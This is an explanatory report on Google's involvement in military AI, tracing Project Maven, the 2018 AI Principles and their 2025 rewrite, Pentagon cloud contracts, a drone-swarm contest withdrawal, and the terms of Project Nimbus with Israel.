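# Google and military AI, from Project Maven to the 2026 Pentagon agreement

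## Project Maven and the 2018 decision to leave it

In 2018, after thousands of employees objected, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, and published a rule against building AI for weapons. By April 2026 it had dropped that rule and agreed to let the Pentagon (which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) use Gemini, its family of general-purpose AI models, on classified networks for any lawful purpose. In the years between, staff pressure, the company's written principles and its contract terms could all have limited how the military used Google's AI, and staff pressure peaked during the 2018 dispute.

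### The programme and its supplier

Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, started Project Maven in April 2017, when American drones were recording more video than the military's analysts could watch. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the programme, describes in Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026) how five people stared at a screen of drone video all day and still missed a lot. Maven's first task was to review some of the video with computer vision, software that learns from labelled pictures to find and name objects in new ones. Work's larger worry was China. He wanted to automate military processes until American forces could get ahead of an opponent's thinking, and drone video was a manageable place to begin.

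The software processed the video one frame at a time and marked any object it recognised from a Pentagon list of up to 38 categories. It worked badly at first. Maven sent its earliest algorithms to Somalia, where the markings flickered on and off because the software would detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next, as Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The operators soon stopped using it. They later started again with a contractor's help, but more than half of its detections were still wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book.

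The Pentagon had little idea how to buy or write such software. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven day to day, told an industry audience in 2017 that no finished product existed and that the government would have to build one "with commercial partners alongside us" (Conger and Cameron, *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*). He most wanted to work with Google. He approached its AI research labs, DeepMind and Google Brain, without success, and ended up with Google Cloud, which rents out computing and was looking for customers.

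A supplier to the Pentagon provides software and engineering help, and the military decides where to run the software and what to do with the results. The supplier may learn little about either. Manson told Hendrix she had learned from her work on Maven that no one gets a full view of how the military uses its tools in a classified setting.

### The contract

Google signed on to Project Maven in September 2017 for 18 months, until March 2019. Because it worked through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, its name stayed out of public view. Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, assured colleagues that neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent and that the Pentagon would "not say anything about Google without our approval".

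Black's emails from that month, which appear in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), are the best evidence of how much money was involved. She put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over the 18 months. Diane Greene, the chief executive of Google Cloud, later told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. Black also wrote that as the programme grew, "expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took this as the revenue Google expected. Her wording could also mean the Pentagon's budget for the whole of Maven, so the figure is better evidence of how much money was at stake than of how much Google expected to earn.

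Working on Maven could help Google win a larger contract. Black called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, apparently meaning the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a single-supplier contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Unlike Amazon and Microsoft, Google did not yet sell cloud services fit for secret data. Black wrote that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's security certification, and she called that "priceless".

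### Was the work "non-offensive"?

When the deal became public, Google said that its technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". It also said it was supplying open-source tools from TensorFlow, its machine-learning library, for use on unclassified data.

The part about human review is accurate. Maven marked objects on a screen for analysts, so it was far from an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. Critics still saw it as a step in that direction. Castelino (2018) wrote in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* that Google's work could help set the stage for fully autonomous drone strikes. The critics had some grounds for concern. Work told Manson that for him AI had always been about the pursuit of autonomy. Pentagon policy, as Manson pointed out to Hendrix, calls for "appropriate levels of human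 judgment over the use of force", a looser standard than a human in the loop for every decision.

Google's engineers were doing more than its talk of open-source tools suggested. According to an internal timeline obtained by The Intercept, they worked continually with the military to improve the product, including its user interface. In October 2017 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, met 50 members of the Google team. A week later a Google Cloud group visited Beale Air Force Base, a hub for drone pilots, to meet the analysts who would test the software. Google had also pitched something much more ambitious than flagging trucks, according to emails described in Quartz's *Google reportedly pitched the US Pentagon a Google Earth-like AI surveillance tool*. Users would be able to click on a building to see everything associated with it, and to monitor vehicles, people and crowds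 across an entire city. Cukor imagined an operator clicking a white dot on a digital map to get its coordinates and target them.

"Non-offensive" is the weakest part of Google's description. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book, reports that Cukor and his backers meant from the outset to use AI to help target people and objects. Kraus adds that Google's algorithms supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended. Google also could not have built a non-offensive limit into the software, so the term described, at most, how Google hoped a customer would use the product. C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD’s controversial Project Maven initiative* pointed out that the same image software could process footage for targeted killings over Afghanistan or for the campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq, with no change to the code.

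Fei-Fei Li, head scientist at Google Cloud, wrote in a September 2017 email that she feared the press would decide Google was secretly building AI weapons, or technology to enable them. She wanted to present the Maven deal as ordinary cloud business and to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI". She was worried about publicity and did not say in the email that Google was building weapons.

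All this comes from leaked emails and Manson's interviews, many with people who had a stake in Maven's reputation. When The Intercept (2019) filed a Freedom of Information Act request for documents on Google's role in Maven, the Pentagon found 5,000 pages and withheld them all, citing a law that protects "critical infrastructure security information". Neither the emails nor Manson's account, as Kraus retells it, links Google's software to a particular strike, but outsiders can't rule out such a link without the withheld documents.

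### From an internal post to 1 June

Several senior engineers had objected privately before most of the company knew about Maven. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, then drew attention to it in an internal post, according to colleagues cited in AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*. By late February 2018, the news had spread across Google's mailing lists. The technology site Gizmodo broke the story on 6 March. Google confirmed the work the same day to Vanian, who reported it in *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (2018).

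Staff raised Maven at TGIF, the weekly meeting at which anyone could question the company's leaders. One woman said that she had left a job at the Pentagon to avoid contributing to military technology, and asked how she could let management know that this was not okay. Sergey Brin, Google's cofounder, replied that she already had a powerful voice because she could ask that question there. According to *Inside Google’s Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), organisers then made sure that someone asked about Maven at TGIF every week, counted the colleagues who quit, handed out stickers and made mocking memes. Management held three town halls on the ethics of AI.

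Meanwhile, Google employees were signing a letter to Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive. It had more than 3,100 signatures, including dozens from senior engineers, when Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported on it in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," the signatories wrote. They argued that Maven put Google's reputation at risk and contradicted its core values. They asked Pichai to cancel the project and, going well beyond that one drone contract, to enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology" (quoted in Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). About 4,000 people had signed by mid-May, and nearly 5,000 eventually did.

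In May about a dozen employees resigned. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) reports that some of them thought humans, not algorithms, should do potentially lethal work, or that Google should stay out of military work altogether. Others had lost faith in executives who, they felt, had become less open and less willing to listen. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland who says her work would have enabled later stages of Maven, told Kowitt that it was "such a betrayal". Executives had defended the contract as support for "our" military, but that phrase did not always appeal to employees, who were spread around the world.

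In the same month, more than 90 academics signed an open letter calling on Google to end its work on Maven and back a treaty against autonomous weapons, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. They feared an alliance between companies that hold personal data on people worldwide and "one country's military". Over 700 had signed by the start of June, and Castelino later put the number above 1,000.

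On 1 June, Greene told her cloud staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven" (Fortune, *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). She reportedly cited the backlash (Fox News, *Google set to end involvement in controversial Project Maven*).

### What Google gave up, and who took over

The signatories had asked Google to cancel the contract, but Google only decided not to renew it, with nine months of work still to run. The Intercept reported at the time that Google had not committed to forgoing other military AI contracts, and Greene's division was still pursuing JEDI. The AI Principles that Google published a week later ruled out AI for weapons but allowed other work with armed forces.

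Google's exit from Maven was incomplete. In 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept that another, unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google Cloud's basic computing service. He said the new contractor would not use Google's specialised AI services. He did not explain what Google would earn or which parts of Maven would run on its machines.

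The Pentagon kept Google's algorithms after March 2019. Another company maintained them, Kraus writes, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the Maven work. By then Cukor had turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had used in Afghanistan, to build his map. Over about six months, Palantir developed a pilot of what became Maven Smart System, a platform that puts AI detections and many other feeds on one display. Amazon and Microsoft also supply Maven. By 2026 every US combatant command was using the platform, and American forces were choosing targets in Iran with its help. Google's staff had much less effect on what the Pentagon could do than on what their own company did.

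### Why the protest worked

The number of employees who protested does not by itself explain Google's decision to leave Maven. Google and its parent company, Alphabet, had more than 100,000 employees by 2019, so even 5,000 signatures represented only about one in twenty, and a company that size could replace the dozen people who resigned. Later in 2018, Pichai played down the pressure. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said, adding that he had listened to the people actually building AI. But dozens of senior engineers had signed the letter, so listening to AI specialists may have largely meant giving way to the protest.

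The Pentagon wanted those specialists, and Google needed to keep attracting them. One employee who resigned told Gizmodo, "I could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google". Google also had a culture of open argument, with mailing lists and meetings that staff could use to organise. The contract was small, and losing $15 million of work mattered little compared with the damage to Google's image that Li had feared, especially while the company could still bid for JEDI.

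Several of these conditions no longer hold. Laura Nolan told Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that Google learned from Maven to crack down on internal communication and shut many mailing lists and its internal social network. She said that layoffs have weakened staff further and that companies now think AI may replace engineers. Employees wrote another open letter in 2026, against the Gemini agreement, and gathered about a thousand signatures, but Google did not change course.

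### The case against leaving

Maven's supporters thought that refusing the work was the unethical choice. The Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body then chaired by Eric Schmidt, Alphabet's former executive chairman, compared the race to adopt AI to the race for nuclear weapons in the 1940s. Anyone who accepts that comparison will think that a leading American company's refusal helps America's rivals. Cukor also made a humanitarian argument. He gave some of his suppliers a book about the rescue of Yazidi women from the Islamic State, because he believed that better intelligence from AI might have made an American rescue possible.

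The harshest criticism came after the US withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, during which an American drone strike killed ten civilians. Maven was not used in the strike. A member of the Maven team wrote that the ten "would have been alive" if Google's resistance had not delayed AI on drone cameras. That claim is hard to establish, because Maven kept Google's algorithms until early 2020, when Apple's purchase ended their use. The software would also have had to recognise civilians in a live operation, and its record in the field had been poor. Kraus accepts that AI can spot people whom human screeners miss, but notes that faster targeting may also tempt commanders into more strikes. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract said that people always claim it will save lives but "don't really specify how."

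Another objection was that leaving would achieve nothing. If Google was supplying only open-source software, as it said, the military could keep using that software without Google's help or consent. This somewhat weakens the argument that a boycott could stop Maven, though the Pentagon had wanted Google's engineers at least as much as its code.

Google never agreed that Maven had been wrong. In April 2018 it was still defending the technology as "intended to save lives" and to spare people tedious work. It also denied that it had turned its back on the armed forces. In a 2019 email, Walker listed cybersecurity, search and rescue, training and health care among the military work Google was still exploring. He added that Google's internal ethics review had approved the company taking over Maven.

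## The AI Principles: what they ruled out, what they allowed and how they were rewritten

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement about Maven. Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", but also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", which left it free to change them. Seven of the principles were aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. The limits on military work were in a separate list headed "AI applications we will not pursue".

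### The four exclusions

Google said it would not design or deploy AI in four areas: technologies likely to cause overall harm; weapons and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people"; surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"; and technology whose purpose is contrary to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

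The exclusion for overall harm let Google proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks and it added safety constraints. The weapons exclusion had no such exception, so Google could not build a missile's guidance system even if it believed the missile would do more good than harm.

The reach of the weapons rule depended on how Google interpreted "principal purpose" and "directly facilitate". Software that steers a missile has an obvious principal purpose, but software that finds vehicles in video can help a rescue team or a military targeting team, so someone at Google had to decide which use was the principal one. If an analyst checked the software's markings and a commander then ordered a strike, Google could also argue that its part was indirect.

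It is therefore unclear whether the rule would have excluded Maven. It would have allowed the project if the main purpose was to save lives, as Google maintained, but probably not if it was to help target people, as Cukor intended. In a companion post, Google Cloud promised more broadly that Google would not support "the use of AI for weaponized systems", but conceded that the company could not "control all downstream uses of our technology".

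The surveillance exclusion was even looser. Governments disagree about how much spying is acceptable, and Google named no treaty or court that would settle which norms counted. The human rights exclusion depended on a technology's purpose, so it did not clearly cover a lawful product that a customer used unlawfully. All four exclusions applied only to "designing or deploying AI", which does not obviously include renting storage and processors to an army. Cloud computing was what Google most wanted to sell to the Pentagon.

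Google then said it would continue its military work in cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. It said it would "actively look for more ways to augment the critical work of these organizations". The Maven letter had sought a much wider ban than the principles imposed.

For technologies with several uses, Google said it would consider how easily someone could adapt them to a harmful use, how widely available they already were, how large their impact would be and whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom system. These factors favour sales of standard products that anyone can buy, including sales to military customers.

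### Who applied the rule

By the end of 2018 Google had set up a formal review of new projects, products and deals. A "responsible innovation" team, which included ethicists, lawyers and human rights specialists, made the initial assessments. Senior experts from across Alphabet advised, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. Google reported more than 100 reviews in the first six months and said most cases had fitted the principles. *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page outline from Google, compares the method to case law: reviewers apply precedents, and each decision can become a new one.

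Google Cloud also had its own committee for reviewing deals, known internally as Lemonaid, with about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers. Its best-documented refusal was of a civilian deal, which Reuters described in an article carried by Claims Journal (2021). In October 2020 the committee voted unanimously against building AI to judge creditworthiness for a financial company, because the system might repeat past discrimination. The committee had already rejected three similar proposals, and it now barred all such deals until the problem of bias could be resolved, although Google Cloud had expected this market to become worth billions of dollars a year. Reuters gave no example of a military deal that Google's reviewers had refused.

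The people who reviewed Google's deals all worked for Google, and rights activists told Reuters that such committees could not be truly independent. Google had also planned an external advisory group, but cancelled it in April 2019, just over a week after naming its members, when staff objected to one of them. The responsible innovation team carried out over 500 reviews in 2023. It then lost its leader and Google began to restructure it, according to four people cited in a report that OODA Loop summarised. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details.

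### The exit from JEDI

In October 2018, four months after publishing the principles, Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, the Pentagon cloud contract. Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quotes its two reasons, that "we couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles" and that parts of the contract were "out of scope with our current government certifications".

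The certifications determine how sensitive the data on a supplier's computers may be. On the Pentagon's scale for cloud services, Impact Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified data and Level 6 covers data classified as secret. JEDI required Level 6. Federal News Network (2018) reported that only Amazon seemed to have reached it, while Microsoft had Level 5.

Google could have bid without Level 6, however, because bidders did not need it when they bid. According to the Hudson Institute, the winner would have 180 days after the award to offer services for secret data and 270 days for top secret. Microsoft won JEDI without Level 6 in October 2019, and the Pentagon gave the company a provisional, 90-day authorisation on 12 December (Edwards, 2019).

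Google would have started from much further back, though, and would have had great difficulty delivering JEDI on time, whatever its principles. The Hudson Institute argued that no company without existing clearances could meet either deadline, because the government took too long to process them. When Google later gained FedRAMP High, a US government authorisation for very sensitive unclassified data, Inside Defense's *Google gains 'FedRAMP High' cloud-services security authorization* noted that the company still lagged behind Amazon and Microsoft. Google did not reach Level 5 until 2022.

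The reason based on the principles is harder to assess. JEDI was for general computing, which the 2018 text did not forbid. But a sole supplier would have had to host whatever the Pentagon chose to run, so Google's worry about a lack of assurance was reasonable. Google was willing to host some of the Pentagon's computing. It said that if several suppliers could have shared JEDI, it would have "submitted a compelling solution for portions of it" (Silicon Republic's *No return to JEDI as Google walks away from $10bn Pentagon cloud*). Taking only a portion could have let it avoid both the work it found objectionable and the work it lacked clearance for.

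Google's lack of certifications probably explains most of its decision not to bid for JEDI, since it made a win unlikely with or without the AI principles. The principles may still have been the deciding factor, and they gave Google a reason that its staff would welcome so soon after Maven. But Google later joined JEDI's replacement while the 2018 principles were still in force, which suggests they were not the main cause.

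### What the same rule let through

Google's work for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies grew steadily under the 2018 principles. In 2020 it signed a deal with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, to provide software for managing applications on Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. The contract was worth "seven figures", according to ITPro's *Google Cloud secures deal with the US Department of Defense*. In November 2020 the CIA picked Google as one of five suppliers for a cloud contract serving the US intelligence agencies. Google signed Project Nimbus, its contract with the Israeli government, in 2021. In 2022 it founded Google Public Sector, a unit that sells to US government bodies.

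Meanwhile, the Pentagon had cancelled JEDI and replaced it with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), worth up to $9 billion. In December 2022 it awarded JWCC contracts to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which would compete for individual orders. Having several suppliers removed Google's objection to a single-supplier contract. Google could also decline an order that conflicted with its principles, at least before accepting the work.

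Google received Level 5 authorisation while competing for JWCC, according to DefenseScoop's *DISA approves Google to host more sensitive DOD cloud data*. The approval covered storage, encryption, computing and a system for analysing geospatial data, Washington Technology's *Google Cloud gets DOD's blessing. But will it win contracts?* (2022) reported. Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, who ran the agency that granted it, said it would give "the warfighter another safe, secure cloud-hosting capability". The 2018 rule gave reviewers little reason to object because none of these products has injury as its principal purpose, though soldiers could use several of them to plan an attack.

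Google cleared the certification obstacle in stages. In 2022 it received Level 5 authorisation, which covered sensitive unclassified work. On 28 May 2025 Palmer (2025), a vice president at Google Public Sector, announced Level 6 authorisation for Google Distributed Cloud, including a version that runs disconnected from outside networks. Google already held a top secret accreditation. The Level 6 authorisation closed the gap Google had cited when it left JEDI more than six and a half years earlier. Google had dropped its rule against weapons less than four months before the announcement.

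### The rewrite of February 2025

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced the new principles on 4 February 2025. Their post, *Responsible AI*, replaced the seven aims and four exclusions with three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The full text, *AI Principles*, kept parts of the old version but dropped the list of applications Google would not pursue.

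| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Proceed where likely benefits "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks | Almost the same test, with "substantially outweigh" |
| Overall harm | An exclusion, unless benefits substantially outweigh risks | No exclusion; testing, monitoring and safeguards to reduce harmful outcomes |
| Weapons | Excluded where the principal purpose is to cause or directly facilitate injury | No counterpart |
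| Surveillance | Excluded where it violates "internationally accepted norms" | No counterpart, apart from a general promise to promote privacy and security |
| International law and human rights | Technology with a purpose that contravenes them is excluded | Human oversight and due diligence to align with them, and with "user goals" |
| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |
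| Technologies with several uses | Four factors to weigh | Absent from the principles; the post keeps the question of whether work is bespoke or general-purpose |
| Military work | Named areas remain open | Not mentioned; the post calls for AI that "supports national security" |

The 2018 principles ruled out any technology whose purpose contravened international law. In the new principles, international law is one of several things that Google's oversight should align with, alongside the user's goals, which may conflict with it when the user is an army. Hassabis and Manyika promised that Google's work would "stay consistent with" international law and human rights, but that is a more general commitment than a list of things the company will not build.

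They justified the rewrite by pointing to changes in technology and politics. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology as pervasive as mobile phones, and that the G7 and various standards bodies had since published frameworks that companies could follow. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win, and said companies and governments that share democratic values should work together.

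These are reasons for working with democratic governments, including on defence. They do not explain why Google needed to remove the weapons exclusion, since the old text already allowed much military work. Hassabis and Manyika did not mention weapons or say that Google had removed the four exclusions. They added that Google's terms of use still prohibited illegal uses, but many weapons are legal, so that prohibition does not replace the weapons exclusion.

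Human rights groups objected within days. Human Rights Watch argued that the decision showed why voluntary principles cannot replace regulation and binding law. That argument is hard to answer, because Google had written the rule itself and could remove it without asking anyone outside the company. Amnesty International called the decision a dangerous precedent and warned that AI could contribute to surveillance and killing on a vast scale.

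### Had the principles changed?

Discussing the rewrite in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Hassabis said, "Our values and our intent has not changed." He said the world had changed, with many companies now offering capable models, and that "Western democratic values are under threat". He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though he noted that some countries were building them.

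In an April interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis whether he had compromised. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis had obtained a promise that the military would never use its technology, but Google was now selling that technology to armed forces, including those of the United States and Israel. Hassabis said he had not compromised and that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

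Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in June 2026 over its agreement with the Pentagon, challenged this in an internal channel and later in public. Turner wrote in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis had himself announced the removal of the bans on weapons and surveillance, so he could not also maintain that nothing had changed. He added that Hassabis and other senior staff had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google's rewrite did not cancel that personal pledge. Turner thought the signatories should explain how they could keep it and stay at Google, say they no longer held it, or leave.

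Turner is right about the wording. The 2018 text did include the weighing of benefits and risks, but Google had introduced the exclusions as "in addition to" its objectives, so a weapon could pass the weighing and still be off limits. Hassabis's account makes more sense as a description of how executives think about deals. If they always weighed benefits and risks and rarely needed the exclusions, the rewrite may have felt to them like a small change, but it was a large change for an employee or a customer trying to predict what Google would refuse.

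His point about widely available models has some merit, because one company's refusal achieves less when a buyer can go elsewhere. It also weakens the case that the Pentagon needed Google. Hassabis told Perrigo that for bespoke work Google would choose areas where it was "uniquely suited", such as cyber defence and biosecurity. He treated general-purpose models as closer to a commodity. In April 2026, Google used the same distinction to defend giving the Pentagon classified access to Gemini. A spokesperson said the company was supplying existing models, not developing bespoke ones.

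### The drone-swarm contest

Google's internal review still stopped at least one military project after the company dropped its weapons exclusion. In early 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, and submitted one of the successful proposals. On 11 February, a few weeks after submitting it, the company told the government it was withdrawing. The decision followed an ethics review, according to records cited in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

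In the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, commanders would speak an order such as "left", and software would turn it into instructions for the drones. Later stages called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and then "launch to termination", according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which carries a longer text of the Bloomberg report. A reviewer applying the 2018 principles could have made a strong case that this was a weapon.

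Google gave other reasons for withdrawing. The records show that it officially cited a lack of "resourcing", and a Google Public Sector spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had "decided not to pursue a bid" so that it could focus on projects where its models were most effective. However, Google had already submitted a proposal and advanced. The spokesperson did not address questions about the ethics review. Bloomberg's account, which relies on internal records and unnamed people, establishes that the withdrawal came after the review, but not that ethics decided the matter. A shortage of staff could have contributed, but several employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed by the withdrawal, which suggests that the team had wanted to continue.

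When Google left JEDI, the first reason it gave publicly was its AI Principles. This time it did not mention them, even though the project was much closer to a weapon. Google had no published prohibition to cite, and it may have preferred not to tell the Pentagon that it had ethical objections. As a result, its staff and the public cannot tell what standard the reviewers applied or whether they would refuse a similar project next year.

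A published limit does not settle such cases either. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic, a rival AI company, also applied to the contest while in a public dispute with the Pentagon over the company's restrictions on autonomous weapons. Anthropic judged that its proposal stayed within those restrictions, though the Pentagon did not select it. Because the restrictions were public, outsiders could at least check Anthropic's decision against them.

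Google told the BBC in October 2026 that it reviews public-sector contracts worldwide through a consistent process, which includes checking them against its use policy and AI Principles (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*). Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had resigned from Google DeepMind that month, told the BBC that the company's oversight was too weak for military and classified work. The swarm contest was an easy case for reviewers because the Pentagon had described in advance what the software would do. Reviewers have much less to examine when a customer wants a general-purpose model and will choose its uses later, on networks that Google generally cannot observe.

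## Project Nimbus: the contract with Israel and the firings of 2024

In April 2021 Israel chose Google and Amazon to supply its government with cloud computing under Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to the two companies combined. Google's rule against AI for weapons was in force at the time, but it had little bearing on a sale of general computing and standard AI tools. The contract's terms mattered more, because they would make it hard for Google to learn how an Israeli agency used its services and even harder to stop that use.

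### What Israel bought

Nimbus includes video meetings, machine-learning tools, and the storage and processors an agency needs to run its own software. Google planned a special data centre for Israel, subject to Israeli law, according to internal company reports described in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). Google's staff estimated this could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including revenue from private customers such as the drug company Teva.

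Israel's Finance Ministry ran the tender and announced in 2021 that the project would serve "the government, the defense establishment and others". A procurement document lists bodies that must buy any cloud services they need from Google or Amazon, unless two government committees grant an exemption. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) reported that these bodies include the Bank of Israel, the airports authority, a body that expands settlements in the West Bank, and two state-owned arms makers, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries. The list does not show what the arms makers buy or from which supplier. Rafael announced in 2023 that it was moving some unclassified work to Amazon, and The Intercept later reported that Google sells cloud services to Israel Aerospace Industries.

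Google also runs an online marketplace where Israeli agencies can get other companies' software. It offers Foundry, a data-analysis tool from Palantir, which built Maven's map after Google left.

### What the terms let Google refuse

Google cannot choose which Israeli agencies it serves under the contract. Before the award, its staff wrote that the company was "not permitted to restrict" which services and information the government moved to the cloud, and they named the Defense Ministry and the Israeli Security Agency, or Shin Bet. When reporters asked a Finance Ministry lawyer in 2021 whether the suppliers could ever end service, he replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no."

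Google has repeatedly said that Israeli ministries agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. The procurement document contradicts at least the claim about the terms of service. Israel adjusted the suppliers' service agreements, and "the Adjusted Terms of Service are the only terms that shall apply", according to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024). The Finance Ministry keeps the adjusted terms confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with the usual ones. Israel did agree to the acceptable use policy, but Google's staff thought there was a "relatively low risk" of a breach because they saw the policy mainly as a ban on posting harmful content. They also noted that any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements would be settled in the customer's favour.

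+972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and The Guardian investigated the contract in October 2025. They drew on Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract, and on unnamed people familiar with the negotiations. According to +972, Google and Amazon are not allowed to restrict how Israel uses their products, even when the use breaks their terms of service. This matches what Google staff had written in 2021, so the claim does not depend on the unnamed sources.

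Google's staff expected "very limited visibility" into what Israel did with the software. The company was to set up a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would train with the security agencies and receive information that they could not share with the rest of Google. These employees might therefore know about a military use that Google's reviewers and executives were unaware of.

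If a foreign court or police force demands Israeli data, Google must notify Israel as early as possible and "Reject, Appeal, and Resist" the demand. It must consult the Israeli authorities before answering, and in some cases get their approval. Google's staff recognised that this "could cause us to breach international legal orders".

Sometimes a court also forbids a cloud company to tell the customer about a demand. The Guardian and +972 reported that Israel required a secret signal for those cases, which the outlets called the "winking mechanism". According to Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code*, the company pays the Finance Ministry an amount that corresponds to the telephone code of the country concerned. A payment based on 39, for example, would indicate Italy. Google and Amazon denied any legal wrongdoing in statements to Android Authority. The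 reports establish that Israel demanded the signal and that the companies agreed to it, but not that Google has ever sent one.

### If Google suspected a forbidden use

Google Cloud's public terms forbid uses that can cause death or serious injury. If Google suspected that an Israeli military unit was using its AI tools to choose people to attack, and the unit were an ordinary customer, Google could investigate and then suspend the account.

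Google would struggle to confirm the suspicion under Nimbus. It could presumably see how much computing the unit bought, but not necessarily how the unit used it. Members of the cleared team might know more but be unable to tell their managers. The Defense Ministry could decline to explain if Google asked.

Even with proof, Google would have to identify a contract term that the unit had broken. Customers may use the services, in the words of Google's staff, "for any reason except violation of applicable law to the Customer", which here means Israeli law. If the attacks were lawful in Israel, Google would probably have no contractual ground to object. Israel can also change the contract unilaterally, as Google lawyer Edward du Boulay warned executives in December 2020. He added that the company would have "almost no ability to sue" for damages if Israel went beyond the permitted uses.

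Google could switch the service off, but it would then probably be in breach of contract, and would have to defend itself in Israel's courts. The public documents don't show what penalty it would owe. Google would also risk a business that it expected to be worth billions, and could harm civilian agencies if Israel retaliated by moving them elsewhere. Waiting for the contract to expire would be slow, because its first term runs for seven years and Israel can extend it to as many as 23, with "limited ability for Google to walk away".

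Israel had sensible reasons to want such terms, since a government that moves its central bank and airports onto foreign companies' computers needs to know that a boycott campaign or a change of chief executive won't cut them off. But the same guarantee covers the army. Microsoft, which is not a Nimbus supplier, said in September 2025 that it had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's Defense Ministry after reports of mass surveillance, and Google appears to have given up by contract its right to do the same.

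### "Not directed at" military work

Google's standard defence is that Nimbus is not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". In April 2024 a spokesperson said it served ministries such as finance, health care, transport and education.

Days later, TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry* described a draft contract dated 27 March 2024. The Defense Ministry already had its own "landing zone", a secure entry point to Google Cloud, and wanted help opening it to "multiple units". Google would bill the ministry more than $1 million for a year of consulting, after a 15% discount under the Nimbus framework. TIME's copy was unsigned, though a Google employee had commented that the signatures would be "completed offline as it's an Israel/Nimbus deal". The draft is good evidence that the ministry was a customer,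 but weaker evidence that the consulting went ahead. It specified no military application, and TIME found no evidence that Israel was using Google Cloud to choose targets.

The Defense Ministry was also an important customer. The New York Times reported on Google's internal documents in December 2024, and *Google Stakeholders Alarmed By Ethical Challenges of Contract with Israeli Government* (Today's General Counsel, 2024) puts the ministry's share of the deal at $525 million. According to KQED, Pichai described Nimbus in 2023 as a request for proposals from the Finance Ministry. The Finance Ministry did run the tender, but his description left out the army, which the Israeli government named as a partner.

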